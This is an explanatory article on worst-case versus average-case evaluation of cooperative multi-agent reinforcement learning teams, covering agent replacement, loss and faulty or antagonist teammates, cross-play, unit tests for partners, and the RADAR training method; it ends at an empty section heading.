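# Worst-case and average-case performance in evaluating cooperative multi-agent systems

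## Cooperative teams, team return and changes of membership

A cooperative multi-agent system is a group of agents (robots, drones, software programs) that act in the same environment towards a shared goal. Researchers usually judge such a team by its average-case performance, which is its mean score over many runs with every member behaving as it did in training. Worst-case evaluation instead takes the lowest score over a stated set of conditions. The conditions considered here are mostly changes to the team itself. Robots break down, get new software, go in for maintenance and are replaced by other robots, and an intact team's mean score gives little information about how the remaining robots will perform.

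Sun, Xu and Malikopoulos (2026), in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss*, train groups of warehouse robots to keep working when messages fail to arrive. The simulated warehouse in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) is simpler. Its robots fetch requested shelves, carry them to a workstation and put them back. Each robot observes only a 3×3 patch of floor, and reward comes only with a completed delivery. In the example used here, four such robots, A, B, C and D, share one reward of 1 for every delivery.

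### The formal model

The standard model of a team like this is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes it as follows. The world has a state $s$, which here includes where the robots and shelves are and which orders are open. At each step all the agents choose actions simultaneously, and the state changes with probabilities that depend on the old state and the joint action. The team then receives a single reward, and each agent receives its own observation. No robot observes the full state, so robot $i$ acts on its history $h_i$, the record of what it has observed and done so far. Its policy $\pi_i$ is the rule that turns histories into actions, and the four policies together form the joint policy $\pi$.

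The problem is cooperative because the robots share a single reward. Robot A gains exactly as much when it backs out of an aisle to let B deliver a shelf as when it delivers one itself.

The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, that is, over one run of the task from start to finish. Rewards that come later often count for less, by a discount factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a delivery at step 100 adds about 0.37 to the return where an immediate one would add 1. With $\gamma = 1$, which works for tasks of fixed length, the return in the warehouse is just the number of deliveries. The team's objective is the expected return, which Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write as

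$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim \rho_0}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0\Big]\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\rho_0$ is the distribution of starting states. The inner expectation averages over the randomness within an episode from a fixed starting state, and the outer one averages over starting states. The joint policy $\pi$ is fixed throughout, so $J$ is the value of one particular team and does not account for changes of membership.

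### How training makes members depend on each other

There are too many joint policies to find a good one by trying them all. Amato calculates that for four agents with four actions and five possible observations each, and histories ten steps long, the number of joint policies has more than 23 million digits. Reinforcement learning instead runs many simulated episodes and shifts the policies towards actions that led to higher returns. In the most common arrangement, centralised training for decentralised execution, the training algorithm has access to every agent's observations and actions, and often to the true state. After training, each agent chooses its actions using only its own history.

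The partners in those simulated episodes normally come from the same training run. In this method, called self-play, agents train with one another, often as copies of a single network, and researchers then test them with the same partners. Training rewards an action only for how well it worked with those partners.

Some of what the agents learn this way is arbitrary. Two robots that meet head-on in an aisle can avoid a collision by both swerving left or both swerving right, and which rule they learn in a training run is a matter of chance. Robots from separate runs would then crash half the time, as *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) points out.

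Agents can also become dependent on their partners because they meet too few situations in training, and this may account for more of the lost return than clashing conventions do. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) trained ten teams separately in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, and then tested the agents in cross-play, meaning with partners from a different training run. In one kitchen the mean return fell from 163 to 59. Clashing conventions explained only part of this. A partner with slightly different timing, or a different route round the counter, led the agents into situations they had never met in training, where they got stuck. The researchers then started training episodes from states that mixed pairs had reached, while still training each team only with itself. The cross-play return in that kitchen rose to 140.

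The dependence isn't universal. In the game's most cramped kitchen, the same self-play agents scored 259 with their own partners and 257 with new ones. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports much the same for simulated driving, where independently trained drivers drove together about as well as drivers from one run. The dependence also varies with how the policy is produced. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write policies as program code. The models could test their code only in self-play, but they were told that the eventual partner would be a stranger. On one layout of the harder OvercookedV2, where the score of agents trained by ordinary self-play drops from 145 to −81 with new partners, code by Claude Fable 5.1 went from 174 to 172. On another layout, code by Claude Opus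 5 fell from 209 to 120. A high self-play score therefore doesn't show whether a policy will do well with other partners, which has to be tested directly.

Most research has not needed that test because it treats the team as fixed. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the field as working mainly in closed settings, where the important factors stay constant. When the team changes, the usual remedy is to retrain from scratch, according to *Generalization in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Mahajan, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2022).

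### Three kinds of agent change

A team's composition consists of the agents in it and the policies they run. An agent change can alter this composition in three different ways.

**Replacement by another competent agent.** Robot D goes in for maintenance and a newer model takes its shift. The newcomer is good at the job and wants deliveries as much as the others do, but it swerves right where D swerved left. Cooperation of this sort is the subject of ad hoc teamwork, which Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, define as the problem of designing agents that can collaborate with new teammates without prior coordination. The field assumes that the newcomer means well: *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) lists collaborative teammates among its key assumptions. Competent doesn't have to mean equally fast, though. Thakur and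 Singhal (2026), in *Turnover-Orthogonal Credit Assignment for Open-Team Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a slow agent that takes over from a fast one in the middle of an episode. The return may drop even if the remaining agent does exactly what it did before, so a lower return is not yet proof of bad teamwork. (Regret, which compares a policy with the best one possible alongside the same teammates, deals with this.)

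**Permanent loss.** D's motor burns out and no spare arrives, so A, B and C have to cover D's part of the hall. Lamenza, de Souza and Endler (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, simulated this with drones that collect readings from ground sensors. Any drone could fail at any step and never come back. They compared a policy trained only in teams of five with one trained in teams of one to eight, starting both with five drones. As failures became more likely, the success rate of the policy trained only in teams of five fell sharply, while the other kept succeeding. They trained each policy only once, so luck in training could explain some of the gap, but the gap was large.

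A temporary outage is a milder disruption. During a run with 96 real robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), one robot lost the link to a motion sensor at 11:24 and was working again by 11:37, while the other 95 carried on. Each robot was running its own episodes, so the absence had little effect on the others. In a team with a shared task, an outage raises two separate questions: how much the team still achieves during the outage (robustness) and how well it recovers afterwards (resilience).

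**Faulty or hostile behaviour.** D is still there and moving, but it does the wrong things. Phan, Belzner and colleagues (2021), in *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition*, built a small simulated factory in which agents travel along conveyor belts from machine to machine. A misbehaving agent can sit on the entry path and block every agent behind it. To represent such failures, they trained antagonists, agents whose reward is the negative of what the rest of the team earns. A real fault would rarely work so precisely against the team. Faults can also be partial. In one of their tests, Li and colleagues let a single agent follow its trained policy with weight 0.8 and a random or harmful one with weight 0.2.

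Thakur and Singhal represent turnover as a change in the set of active agents, removing those who leave at each step and adding those who join. This covers replacement and loss but not faults, because a faulty robot remains a member and only its policy changes. The definition of a composition therefore has to include policies as well as names.

The distinction between losing an agent and having a faulty one is less clear than it looks. When a drone fails in the simulation by Lamenza and colleagues, it disappears from the other drones' observations. A warehouse robot whose motor fails stays where it stopped. If it stopped at the entrance to an aisle, the other robots face a problem much closer to the blocked factory entrance than to a missing robot. Two studies of the loss of an agent can therefore test very different conditions.

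### Average over what, and worst of what?

Suppose the warehouse's owner wants to know how good the team is. The table gives invented figures for four team compositions and two starting states. Each entry is the average number of deliveries per episode over many episodes.

| Composition | Orders spread over the hall | Orders all in one narrow aisle | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D as trained | 26 | 20 | 23 |
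| D replaced by a competent robot | 24 | 10 | 17 |
| D gone | 14 | 18 | 16 |
| D present but blocking the way | 12 | 4 | 8 |

The usual report would give 23, the mean for the team as trained. The mean over all four compositions is 16. The owner who asks for "the worst case" could get any of four answers:

- 13, the mean over compositions for the worse starting state (the narrow aisle)
- 12, the mean over compositions after taking each one's worse starting state
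- 8, the mean over starting states for the worst composition
- 4, the worst composition in its worst starting state

All of these are correct, but even the ranking of team compositions depends on which one is used. Averaged over starts, the team does slightly better with a substitute for D than with nobody in D's place (17 against 16). At its worst start, it does clearly worse with the substitute (10 against 14), because a substitute with the wrong habits gets in the others' way in a narrow aisle.

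Episodes form a separate level below starting states. The entry of 4 could mean four deliveries in every episode, or it could mean none in half of the episodes, where D jams the aisle at once, and eight in the rest, where D jams it a little later. The minimum over single episodes would be 4 in the first case and 0 in the second. This minimum is unreliable because running more episodes can lower it but never raise it. Most worst-case measures for teams therefore average over episodes first and then take the minimum over compositions.

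The remaining level is the agents within a team. They all share the same return, so averaging over them requires a count of what each robot did. Twenty deliveries could be five per robot, or ten each by A and B while C and D stand idle. The mean per robot is five in both cases, but in the second the owner would not notice the loss of D, while the loss of A would be serious. Dividing by the number of robots can also reverse a comparison. In the narrow aisle, the full team makes 20 deliveries and the three robots left after D breaks down make 18, so the mean rises from five to six although the team delivers less.

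Dividing the return by the number of agents still makes sense for comparing how well the remaining agents cope under different conditions, although the owner with shelves to ship needs the total. Phan and colleagues score only the agents under test, leaving out the test partners and antagonists they add. They divide by the number of agents under test because otherwise the cases with few antagonists would dominate the results.

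Published scores differ in these ways, often without much comment. The objective $J$ averages over episodes and starting states for one team. Mahajan and colleagues add a third expectation, over a distribution of team compositions, so their objective rewards a policy for doing well with the teams that come up most often. Lamenza and colleagues warn that pooling scores over configurations can conceal weak ones, and their own results include an example. Their new method finished missions 7.2 seconds faster than the baseline on average across team sizes, but its success rate with a lone drone was 6.5 percentage points lower. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) reports mean cross-play scores over all the trained models and again after removing the worst one. Phan and colleagues run each test composition 50 times, average the runs for each composition, and report the lowest average.

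## How a high mean can hide a fragile team

A mean return measures performance only on the team compositions tested. When training and testing use the same single composition, neither rewards behavior that helps only after a member has failed. Two teams can therefore have the same mean return even though only one can cope with losing a member. The less robust team may even score slightly higher, because caution and spare capacity usually reduce returns somewhat when every member is working.

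None of this proves that high-scoring teams are fragile. Only experiments can tell how often they are.

### Wrong distribution and wrong summary

A mean can hide failures for two reasons. If the tests include no agent changes, the mean covers the wrong distribution of episodes. If they include agent changes at a realistic rate, the distribution is right, but averaging hides the few bad episodes among the many normal ones.

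Invented returns for two teams show the difference:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 20 | 18 |
| One member failed | 2 | 14 |
| Mean with failures in 5% of episodes | 19.1 | 17.8 |
| Worst case | 2 | 14 |

In tests without failures, A's mean return is 20 and B's is 18, and running more of these tests wouldn't change A's lead. Suppose the evaluators add failures in 5% of episodes. A's mean becomes 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 2 = 19.1 and B's becomes 17.8, so A is still ahead. The 4.5% drop in A's mean hides a 90% loss of return in the episodes with failures.

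If failures occur in a share $p$ of episodes, A's mean is $20 - 18p$ and B's is $18 - 4p$. The two are equal when

$$20 - 18p = 18 - 4p, \quad\text{so}\quad p = \frac{2}{14} = \frac{1}{7}$$

If a failure occurs in more than one episode in seven, B has the higher mean as well as the better worst case. In general, the ranking by mean flips when the failure rate passes $g/(g+\ell)$, where $g$ is A's lead when both teams are intact (here 2) and $\ell$ is its deficit after a failure (here 12).

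The result depends on whether the failure rate is per robot or per episode. If each robot has a 5% chance of failing, at least one robot in a team of four fails in $1 - 0.95^4$, or 18.5%, of episodes. That is more than one in seven, so B has the higher mean as well (17.3 against 16.7, counting multiple failures in an episode as one).

An owner who trusts the figure of 5% per episode and cares only about the yearly total might still prefer A. Evaluators need new tests to fix a wrong distribution, but they can fix a wrong summary by using the data they already have to report the bad episodes separately.

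### Tests in which nobody fails

*Coach-Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses a small task to show what a test of the intact team misses. Two agents on a 10×10 grid have 20 steps to touch two buttons, and each observes only its own position. Every step subtracts 1 point and every button adds 5. The researchers trained the pair with QMIX, a popular algorithm that combines the agents' separate value estimates into one estimate for the team, and the agents learned to take one button each. The researchers then froze one agent for a whole episode. The other took the shortest path to its own button, touched it, and wandered until time ran out.

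The surviving agent couldn't see that its partner had stopped, but it didn't need to. While the episode is running, the other button hasn't been pressed, and walking over to it wouldn't hurt the performance of a team with both agents working. In a second pair, which had experienced crashes in training, the surviving agent finished the task alone. Both pairs complete the task when both agents work, so a test without crashes gives no reason to prefer either pair.

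The larger drops in performance come from StarCraft II, a battle game that researchers use as a benchmark for teams. In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) trained a team of five agents with QMIX, then interfered with what one agent observed. The team's mean return fell from 20 to 9.4, and its win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%. Making that agent act at random, a much cruder fault, did nearly as much damage. The team then won 3.4% of its battles, with a mean return of 11.1.

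Other researchers soon found the same weakness in a different algorithm, MAPPO. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports that a MAPPO team went from winning every battle on the same map to winning none once one member turned hostile. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that faults hit small teams hardest, but size was little protection against a hostile member in Guo and colleagues' tests. When they repeated the test with teams of eleven, the QMIX team won 2 of 32 battles and the MAPPO team again won none.

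These results cover algorithms from 2018 to 2022 that were not trained to handle failures, and part of the drop may have little to do with teamwork. The two armies in the five-against-five battle are identical. In some runs by Lin and colleagues, the affected member hid until its side had lost, leaving four units to fight five. Even four perfectly coordinated units might lose that battle, so a fall from 99% to 0% doesn't measure how badly the other four adapted. Zhao and colleagues recognised this problem and designed two more StarCraft maps on which the trained team starts with an advantage in strength.

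### Failures that the average dilutes

On one of those maps, the team's eight Marines, which shoot from a distance, fight five Zealots, which have to come close. In each test battle, every Marine had a fixed chance of being crashed, which meant it acted at random for the whole battle. The table compares a team trained with ordinary QMIX to one whose training included crashes, at a rate that rose as the team improved.

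| Chance that a given Marine crashes | Battles won, ordinary training | Battles won, training with crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.1% | 94.2% |
| 5% | 82.3% | 89.4% |
| 10% | 71.6% | 81.1% |

At a crash rate of 1%, the two teams perform equally well on average, even though the test distribution includes crashes. With eight Marines, 92% of battles have no crash, and these battles largely determine the average.

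The published figures allow a rough estimate of what the average conceals. Let $w_0$ be a team's win rate when nobody crashes and $w_1$ its win rate when somebody does. With eight Marines, the share of battles without a crash is $0.99^8 = 0.923$ at the lowest crash rate and $0.95^8 = 0.663$ at the middle one. For ordinary training this gives

$$0.923\,w_0 + 0.077\,w_1 = 94.1, \qquad 0.663\,w_0 + 0.337\,w_1 = 82.3$$

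The solution is a win rate of about 98% without a crash and 52% with one. The same calculation for the team that had trained with crashes gives about 96% and 77%. The two teams differ as teams A and B do, with the crash-trained team slightly worse intact but much better after a failure. The estimate treats a battle with three crashes like a battle with one. The underlying figures are also noisy, with only five training runs per method, and the new method's settings were picked by a search for the best results. Still, a gap of about 25 points in the battles with crashes shrank to a tenth of a point in the average.

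The simplest fix is to score those battles separately. Mguni and colleagues do this with a fault-conditioned win rate, the share of wins among episodes with at least one malfunction. It needs no extra tests, but it is of little use when nearly every episode contains a fault. In their experiments, a fault can occur at any time step. If the rate were 5% per step, 95% of 60-step episodes would contain at least one fault, and the fault-conditioned win rate would be almost the same as the overall one.

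The choice of metric can make a failure look less severe even before anyone averages over episodes. In the StarCraft experiments, the team lost every battle and still kept almost half its return, because the reward counts damage to the enemy as well as victory. The MAPPO team of Guo and colleagues won no battles but destroyed about two of the five enemy units per battle, and its mean return was 11.6 out of 20. If a fault like the one in the experiment by Lin and colleagues occurred in one battle in twenty, the mean return would fall only from 20 to 19.5. The win rate would fall more noticeably, from 98.9% to 94%. Near zero, however, win rates barely distinguish a bad fault from a worse one. Random behaviour and deliberate interference differ by only 3.4 percentage points in win rate, but by 1.7 points out of 20 in return.

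Dilution can happen even when no agent changes. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) searched for starting positions from which a fully working team performs badly. They counted an episode as a failure if its return fell within roughly the lowest 5% of what the same team earned from random starts. In a coin-collecting game, the starts picked by their search methods had a mean return 10 to 29% better than random starts, yet 13% to 25% of their episodes were failures, compared with 8.6% for random starts (tied scores pushed this last figure above 5%). The selected episodes were more extreme in both directions, and anyone comparing only the means would have thought they were the easier tests. This result was an exception, since in most of the other settings the mean fell as failures rose.

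### Unit tests for partners

Separating out the bad episodes helps only if the tests contain some, and difficult situations may be too rare to appear in any practical number of episodes. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, encountered this problem while building agents to play Overcooked with people. They first had people play with the agents, but the players differed so much that a clear result would have required a huge sample. So they borrowed the unit test from software engineering, in which a programmer specifies a difficult input and the correct output. In their tests, the input is a kitchen in a particular state and a partner with a particular habit, and the agent passes if it does the sensible thing within a time limit.

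The tests fall into three categories:

| Category | Example | The agent passes if it |
|---|---|---|
| State robustness | A finished soup is standing on a counter | Picks the soup up and delivers it |
| Agent robustness | The agent blocks a partner who insists on delivering a soup | Gets out of the way |
| Agent robustness with memory | The partner has stopped moving | Takes over the partner's tasks |

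The right move in a state test is the same for every partner, while in an agent test it depends on the partner. The tests with memory cover partner habits that an agent can recognise only over time. For example, a partner who has left the keyboard looks the same at any single moment as one who is thinking.

To write the tests, the researchers listed difficult situations in each category and turned each into one or two concrete cases where the right move would be obvious to any person. They dropped the few situations that had several defensible answers. Then they watched trained agents play, and played with them in deliberately odd ways, to find cases they had missed. Each test has several versions with the cooks and objects in slightly different places, because a learned policy can fail over details that shouldn't matter. They wrote the cases by hand because an adversary controlling the partner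 could block the serving hatch all game. They had developed the method on existing kitchens, so they designed four new ones for the experiments and wrote a new suite of tests for those.

A low score might only mean that the tests were unreasonable, so the researchers checked them with a hand-designed planning agent, which lists the open tasks, picks one and works out a route. Such an agent should behave sensibly in almost any state. At its most capable settings, it passed 86% of the state tests, 95% of the agent tests and 75% of the tests with memory. The planner has almost no memory (it only notices when it has been stuck for a while), so presumably many of the tests in the last category don't really need it.

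None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65% on the tests. They had trained with simulated humans, which were either imitators of recorded human play or versions of the planner. The researchers also computed each agent's validation return, its mean return with 20 simulated humans it had not trained with. Test scores and validation returns often conflicted. The clearest case was diverse starts, a technique in which training episodes begin from states recorded in games between people. It raised the test scores in all but one combination of test category and training partner. But the validation return stayed flat for agents trained with imitators and fell for agents trained with planners, so anyone choosing by validation return would have rejected the technique.

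The contrast is even starker for the simulated humans themselves. The best imitators had a mean validation return of 71.8, not far below the 77.7 for planners fitted to human play. On the state tests, however, the imitators scored 21% and the planners 81%.

The measures didn't always conflict. Training with a varied group of imitators instead of one improved both. Mixing imitators and planners raised the validation return and left the test scores roughly unchanged.

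Unit tests address both faults of the mean by creating the rare situation and scoring it separately. The overall score is still an average over tests, however. An agent that scores 65% could pass each test about two-thirds of the time, or it could always pass most tests and always fail the rest, and these agents would be very different partners. The suite also doesn't measure how often each situation would come up in practice. Knott and colleagues say that even a perfect score wouldn't prove robustness, since the suite contains only the situations that somebody thought of.

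### Does coping with failures cost mean return?

Selecting teams by their mean would favor fragile ones if robustness always lowered the mean, as diverse starts sometimes did. Later work suggests that this trade-off is less general. Gessler and colleagues used varied starting states, a method closely related to diverse starts. In the kitchen where this method more than doubled the return with new partners, it also raised the return with familiar partners from 163 to 184. The return with familiar partners rose from 214 to 269 in another kitchen and changed by at most one point in the remaining three. The method was less reliable on the harder layouts of OvercookedV2. On one of them, the return with familiar partners fell from 194 to 137, and the return with new partners stayed below zero.

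Their results also show how a mean can hide failures within cross-play itself. The original agents scored a mean of 59 with new partners, with a standard deviation of 57. Some pairs played as well as agents from the same training run, and some failed entirely. When agents were trained from varied states, no pair failed entirely. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) reports a similar spread from 30 training runs in a small version of the game. Agents with standard training had a lower mean return and a larger variance with new partners, while agents trained to be averse to strategic risk remained stable.

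How fragile a team becomes seems to depend heavily on what its designers ask for. Chirra and colleagues had language models write policies as code, and told them to maximise the return either with copies of the same policy or with independently written partners. Under the first instruction, more capable models earned more with copies of their own policy, but the gap between that return and the return with other partners also grew. Under the second, more capable models did better with other partners.

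The same study includes a real example like teams A and B, from the cooperative card game Hanabi. Agents trained by a standard self-play method scored 24.5 with their own partners and 4.0 with a program that follows the conventions of human players. Code by Claude Fable 5.1, written without any instruction in those conventions, scored 20.6 and 14.9. By the formula above, the self-play agents have the higher mean as long as they meet the unfamiliar program in fewer than about 27% of games.

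The newest evidence on losing a member shows even less fragility. In Lamenza and colleagues' tests, drone teams that had trained in varying sizes performed about equally well at every failure rate, and experiencing failures during training brought no consistent benefit. The remaining drones can detect that one is gone, and they have already trained in smaller teams. In the two-button task, the remaining agent had no sign that its partner was gone and had never needed to do its partner's half of the job.

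## Measuring worst-case return when teammates are replaced

Comparing two teams' worst cases is fair only if both teams have faced the same disturbances. Phan and colleagues therefore built a test suite of foreign agents, trained in separate runs, and tested every team with agents from it. During a test, foreign agents replace some of the team's members. Only the performance of the remaining members, called the focal agents, counts.

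The paper calls the property it measures resilience, but by Li and colleagues' definitions it is robustness, because the foreign agents stay for the whole episode and the test includes no recovery.

### Test cases and the two scores

A test case is a pair $c = \langle f', R' \rangle$, where $f'$ is a pool of foreign policies, one for each position in the team, and $R'$ is the share of positions that foreign agents take. With four robots and $R' = 1/2$, foreign robots take two positions and the team keeps two. Phan and colleagues call $R'$ the antagonist ratio even when the foreign agents are trying to help.

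The cases belong to three sets:

| Set | Foreign agents | Share of the team | Situation it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | None | 0 | Normal operation |
| Cooperation | Agents that learned to cooperate in another run | 1/2 | Updates and substitutes |
| Failure | Antagonists from another run | 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 | Faults and attacks |

To run a case from the cooperation or failure set, the evaluator draws at random, before each episode, which positions the foreign agents will take. The mixed team plays the episode with all policies frozen, and the evaluator records what the focal agents achieved. The result for the case is the average over 50 such episodes. If $x_{c,e}$ is the focal agents' total score in episode $e$ of case $c$, and $n_c$ is the number of focal agents, this result is

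$$g_c = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{e=1}^{50} \frac{x_{c,e}}{n_c}$$

The score $x$ can be the return or some other measure that suits the task. Cooperation performance is the mean of $g_c$ over the cooperation set. Worst-case performance is the lowest $g_c$ in the cooperation and failure sets together:

$$\text{worst case} = \min_{c \,\in\, \text{cooperation} \,\cup\, \text{failure}} g_c$$

The minimum includes the cooperation cases because a competent but unfamiliar teammate can also hurt a team's performance. A single average over all the cases would be simpler, but strong results in some cases could then offset failures in others. Neither measure was new, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge by citing work from 2005 and 2007, but deep reinforcement learning research had largely neglected both.

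### Dividing by the number of focal agents

Suppose each of four warehouse robots makes five deliveries per episode regardless of its teammates, so the full team makes 20. If antagonists replace one, two or three of the robots, the remaining focal robots make 15, 10 or 5 deliveries in total. The total falls by up to three quarters even though the antagonists haven't slowed anyone down. Dividing by the number of focal robots gives 5 every time, which correctly shows that each remaining robot delivers as much as before.

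The next table has invented averages for a team that does suffer from its new members.

| Foreign robots | Focal robots | Deliveries by focal robots | Deliveries per focal robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 20 | 5.0 |
| Two competent strangers from pool 1 | 2 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Two competent strangers from pool 2 | 2 | 7 | 3.5 |
| One antagonist | 3 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Two antagonists | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Three antagonists | 1 | 3 | 3.0 |

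Cooperation performance is the mean of 4.5 and 3.5, which is 4.0. Worst-case performance is 2.0, from the case with one antagonist. Without the division, the worst case would be the one with three antagonists, mainly because only one robot's deliveries count there. The division draws attention to the more interesting case, in which a single antagonist perhaps blocks an aisle that all three focal robots need.

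One uncooperative teammate could plausibly do more harm than several. *Learning to Contest* (2026) trained cooperative agents to withstand free-riders, with up to four defectors in a group of six. The researchers then trained coalitions of defectors to exploit the finished agents as much as possible. A lone free-rider was the worst case, with an exploitation score between 1.13 and 1.60. For coalitions of two or more, the score fell towards 1.0 because fewer cooperators produced less for the defectors to take. This result may not carry over to antagonists, which aim to harm the other agents rather than benefit themselves. Still, a test suite with only the highest proportion of defectors would have missed the worst case here.

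### An average inside the minimum

The minimum is taken over test cases, not individual episodes. Each case's average also covers different team compositions, because the foreign agents change positions between episodes.

Averaging over which teammate is replaced can hide a weak point. Suppose an antagonist does no harm when it replaces A, B or C, and the focal robots make five deliveries each. When it replaces D, which the others rely on to keep the entrance clear, they make none. The average for the test case is 3.75, which looks tolerable even though the team stops working whenever D is replaced. The measure is the minimum over test cases, each of which is averaged over several team compositions.

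With four robots, an evaluator could score every choice of positions separately, since the three ratios allow only 14 choices. With 16 agents, half of them foreign, there are 12,870 choices, and 50 episodes cover less than half a percent of them. Averaging over positions makes sense if every robot is equally likely to fail, but an attacker who can choose a target would pick D.

### Training the antagonists

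The failure set needs antagonists that can disrupt many different teams. Phan, Gabor and colleagues (2020), in *Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, started from the number of combinations. In a team of $N$ agents with a fixed antagonist ratio $R$, each focal agent can face

$$\binom{N-1}{N R}$$

different groups of antagonists. At a ratio of one half, that is 3 groups for a team of 4 and 6,435 for a team of 16. Training a separate group for every combination is out of the question for large teams.

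The Antagonist-Ratio Training Scheme (ARTS) keeps just two policies for each position, one focal and one antagonistic. In each training episode, antagonists replace a random selection of focal agents. All the policies used in the episode learn at the same time, the focal ones to raise the return and the antagonistic ones to lower it. Only the antagonists can tell which agents are on which side.

The researchers tested ARTS in a simulated factory with teams of four and eight, repeating each training run 50 times. They then paired teams with agents from different training runs. Teams trained without antagonists never completed more than half of their jobs when antagonists held at least three quarters of the positions. Teams trained at an antagonist ratio of 3/4 did much better in those conditions. In the eight-agent factory, however, their completion rate was lower when the agents from other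 runs were cooperative. They seem to have kept out of everyone's way because they could not tell a partner from an antagonist.

The 2021 method, RADAR (Resilient Adversarial value Decomposition with Antagonist-Ratios), draws a new antagonist ratio between 0 and 1 for every ten training episodes, so designers don't need to know in advance how many agents will fail, as they would with a fixed ratio. The focal agents and the antagonists take turns learning, with one side's policies fixed while the other side learns.

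Changing numbers of agents cause a technical problem, because most centralised training algorithms estimate the team's value with a network that has a fixed number of inputs. RADAR uses value decomposition instead, which builds the team's value by adding up one estimate per agent and so works for any number of agents. The two sides need separate sums, since their values are exact opposites and a joint sum would simply come to zero. For the set $F$ of focal agents, training adjusts the individual estimates $Q_i$ so that

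$$\sum_{i \in F} Q_i = \frac{|F|}{N}\, \mathbb{E}[G]$$

where $G$ is the focal agents' return. The factor $|F|/N$ looks odd at first, because it makes the total smaller when there are few focal agents. Dividing both sides by $|F|$ explains it: the average estimate per focal agent is always $\mathbb{E}[G]/N$. If a team of four expects a return of 8, four focal agents have estimates that add up to 8, and two focal agents have estimates that add up to 4. The average is 2 either way. Without the factor, the two agents would average 4, and the scale of the estimates would change with every new ratio.

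### RADAR against conventional training

Phan and colleagues ran their suite on two tasks. In predator-prey, either four predators hunt two prey on a 7×7 grid or eight hunt four on a 10×10 grid. The prey move at random. A predator captures prey by stepping onto its square while another predator is in sight, and the score is the number of captures per focal agent. In the factory, teams of 4 or 16 agents have 50 steps to visit the right machines. Each agent has four tasks, and the score is the share of focal agents that finish all of theirs.

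Before the main experiment, the researchers trained 40 pools of foreign agents to use as test cases, ten for the cooperation set and ten for each of the three failure ratios. They trained every method 20 times for 40,000 episodes and ran all 40 test cases after every ten training episodes, which took 2,000 test episodes each time. This was a lot of testing, but it spared them from training new antagonists against each version of each team.

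RADAR was compared with three conventional cooperative methods and with M3DDPG, which is meant to make agents robust. In one conventional method, each agent learns independently. The other two, COMA and a version of QMIX, train the agents with a shared estimate of the team's value.

| Task | Best in cooperation tests | Best in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey, 4 agents | Conventional methods, narrowly | RADAR and conventional methods, about level |
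| Predator-prey, 8 agents | Conventional methods, narrowly | RADAR |
| Factory, 4 agents | Conventional methods, narrowly | RADAR |
| Factory, 16 agents | RADAR | RADAR |

M3DDPG came last in both tests on all four tasks. The paper presents the scores as learning curves rather than numbers, so the gaps are hard to quantify.

The near-tie in the smallest task may come from the rules of the game. When antagonists hold three of the four positions, the only focal predator can't capture anything unless an antagonist is in sight, and the antagonists can stay away. If every method scores close to zero in such a case, the minimum is close to zero for all of them and can't separate a good team from a bad one. Any suite with a hopeless test case has this problem. For the small factory, where antagonists can block the entrance, Phan and colleagues plotted the best score that any team could expect, which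 at least shows how much of the loss was avoidable. (Regret applies the same idea to every set of teammates.)

In becoming more robust, RADAR lost a little cooperation performance in three of the four tasks. Phan and colleagues suspect that the time spent training with antagonists caused the loss. The published procedure also rounds the number of antagonists up, so if it is followed literally, nearly every training episode contains at least one antagonist and the whole team hardly ever trains together.

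### Are larger teams more robust?

A larger team should cope better with failures because more agents are left to take over the work. RADAR's results fit this expectation, with better worst-case scores for the larger team in both tasks. The conventional methods' results did not. In the factory, their worst-case scores were lower with 16 agents than with 4, even though the share of antagonists was the same.

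This result doesn't prove that size made the conventional teams fragile, because they may never have learned the larger task properly. Phan and colleagues also trained a version of RADAR without antagonists, which is close to conventional training. With 16 agents, this version did worse than full RADAR even in tests without foreign agents, so some of the weakness was present before any agent failed. In a more extreme example from the 2020 experiments, agents that learned independently and without antagonists didn't complete a single job in the eight-agent factory.

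To isolate the effect of size, an evaluator would need to compare each team's worst-case score with its own ideal score. The suite includes the cases needed for this comparison, but the headline measure excludes the ideal set.

### Why preparing for the extreme case failed

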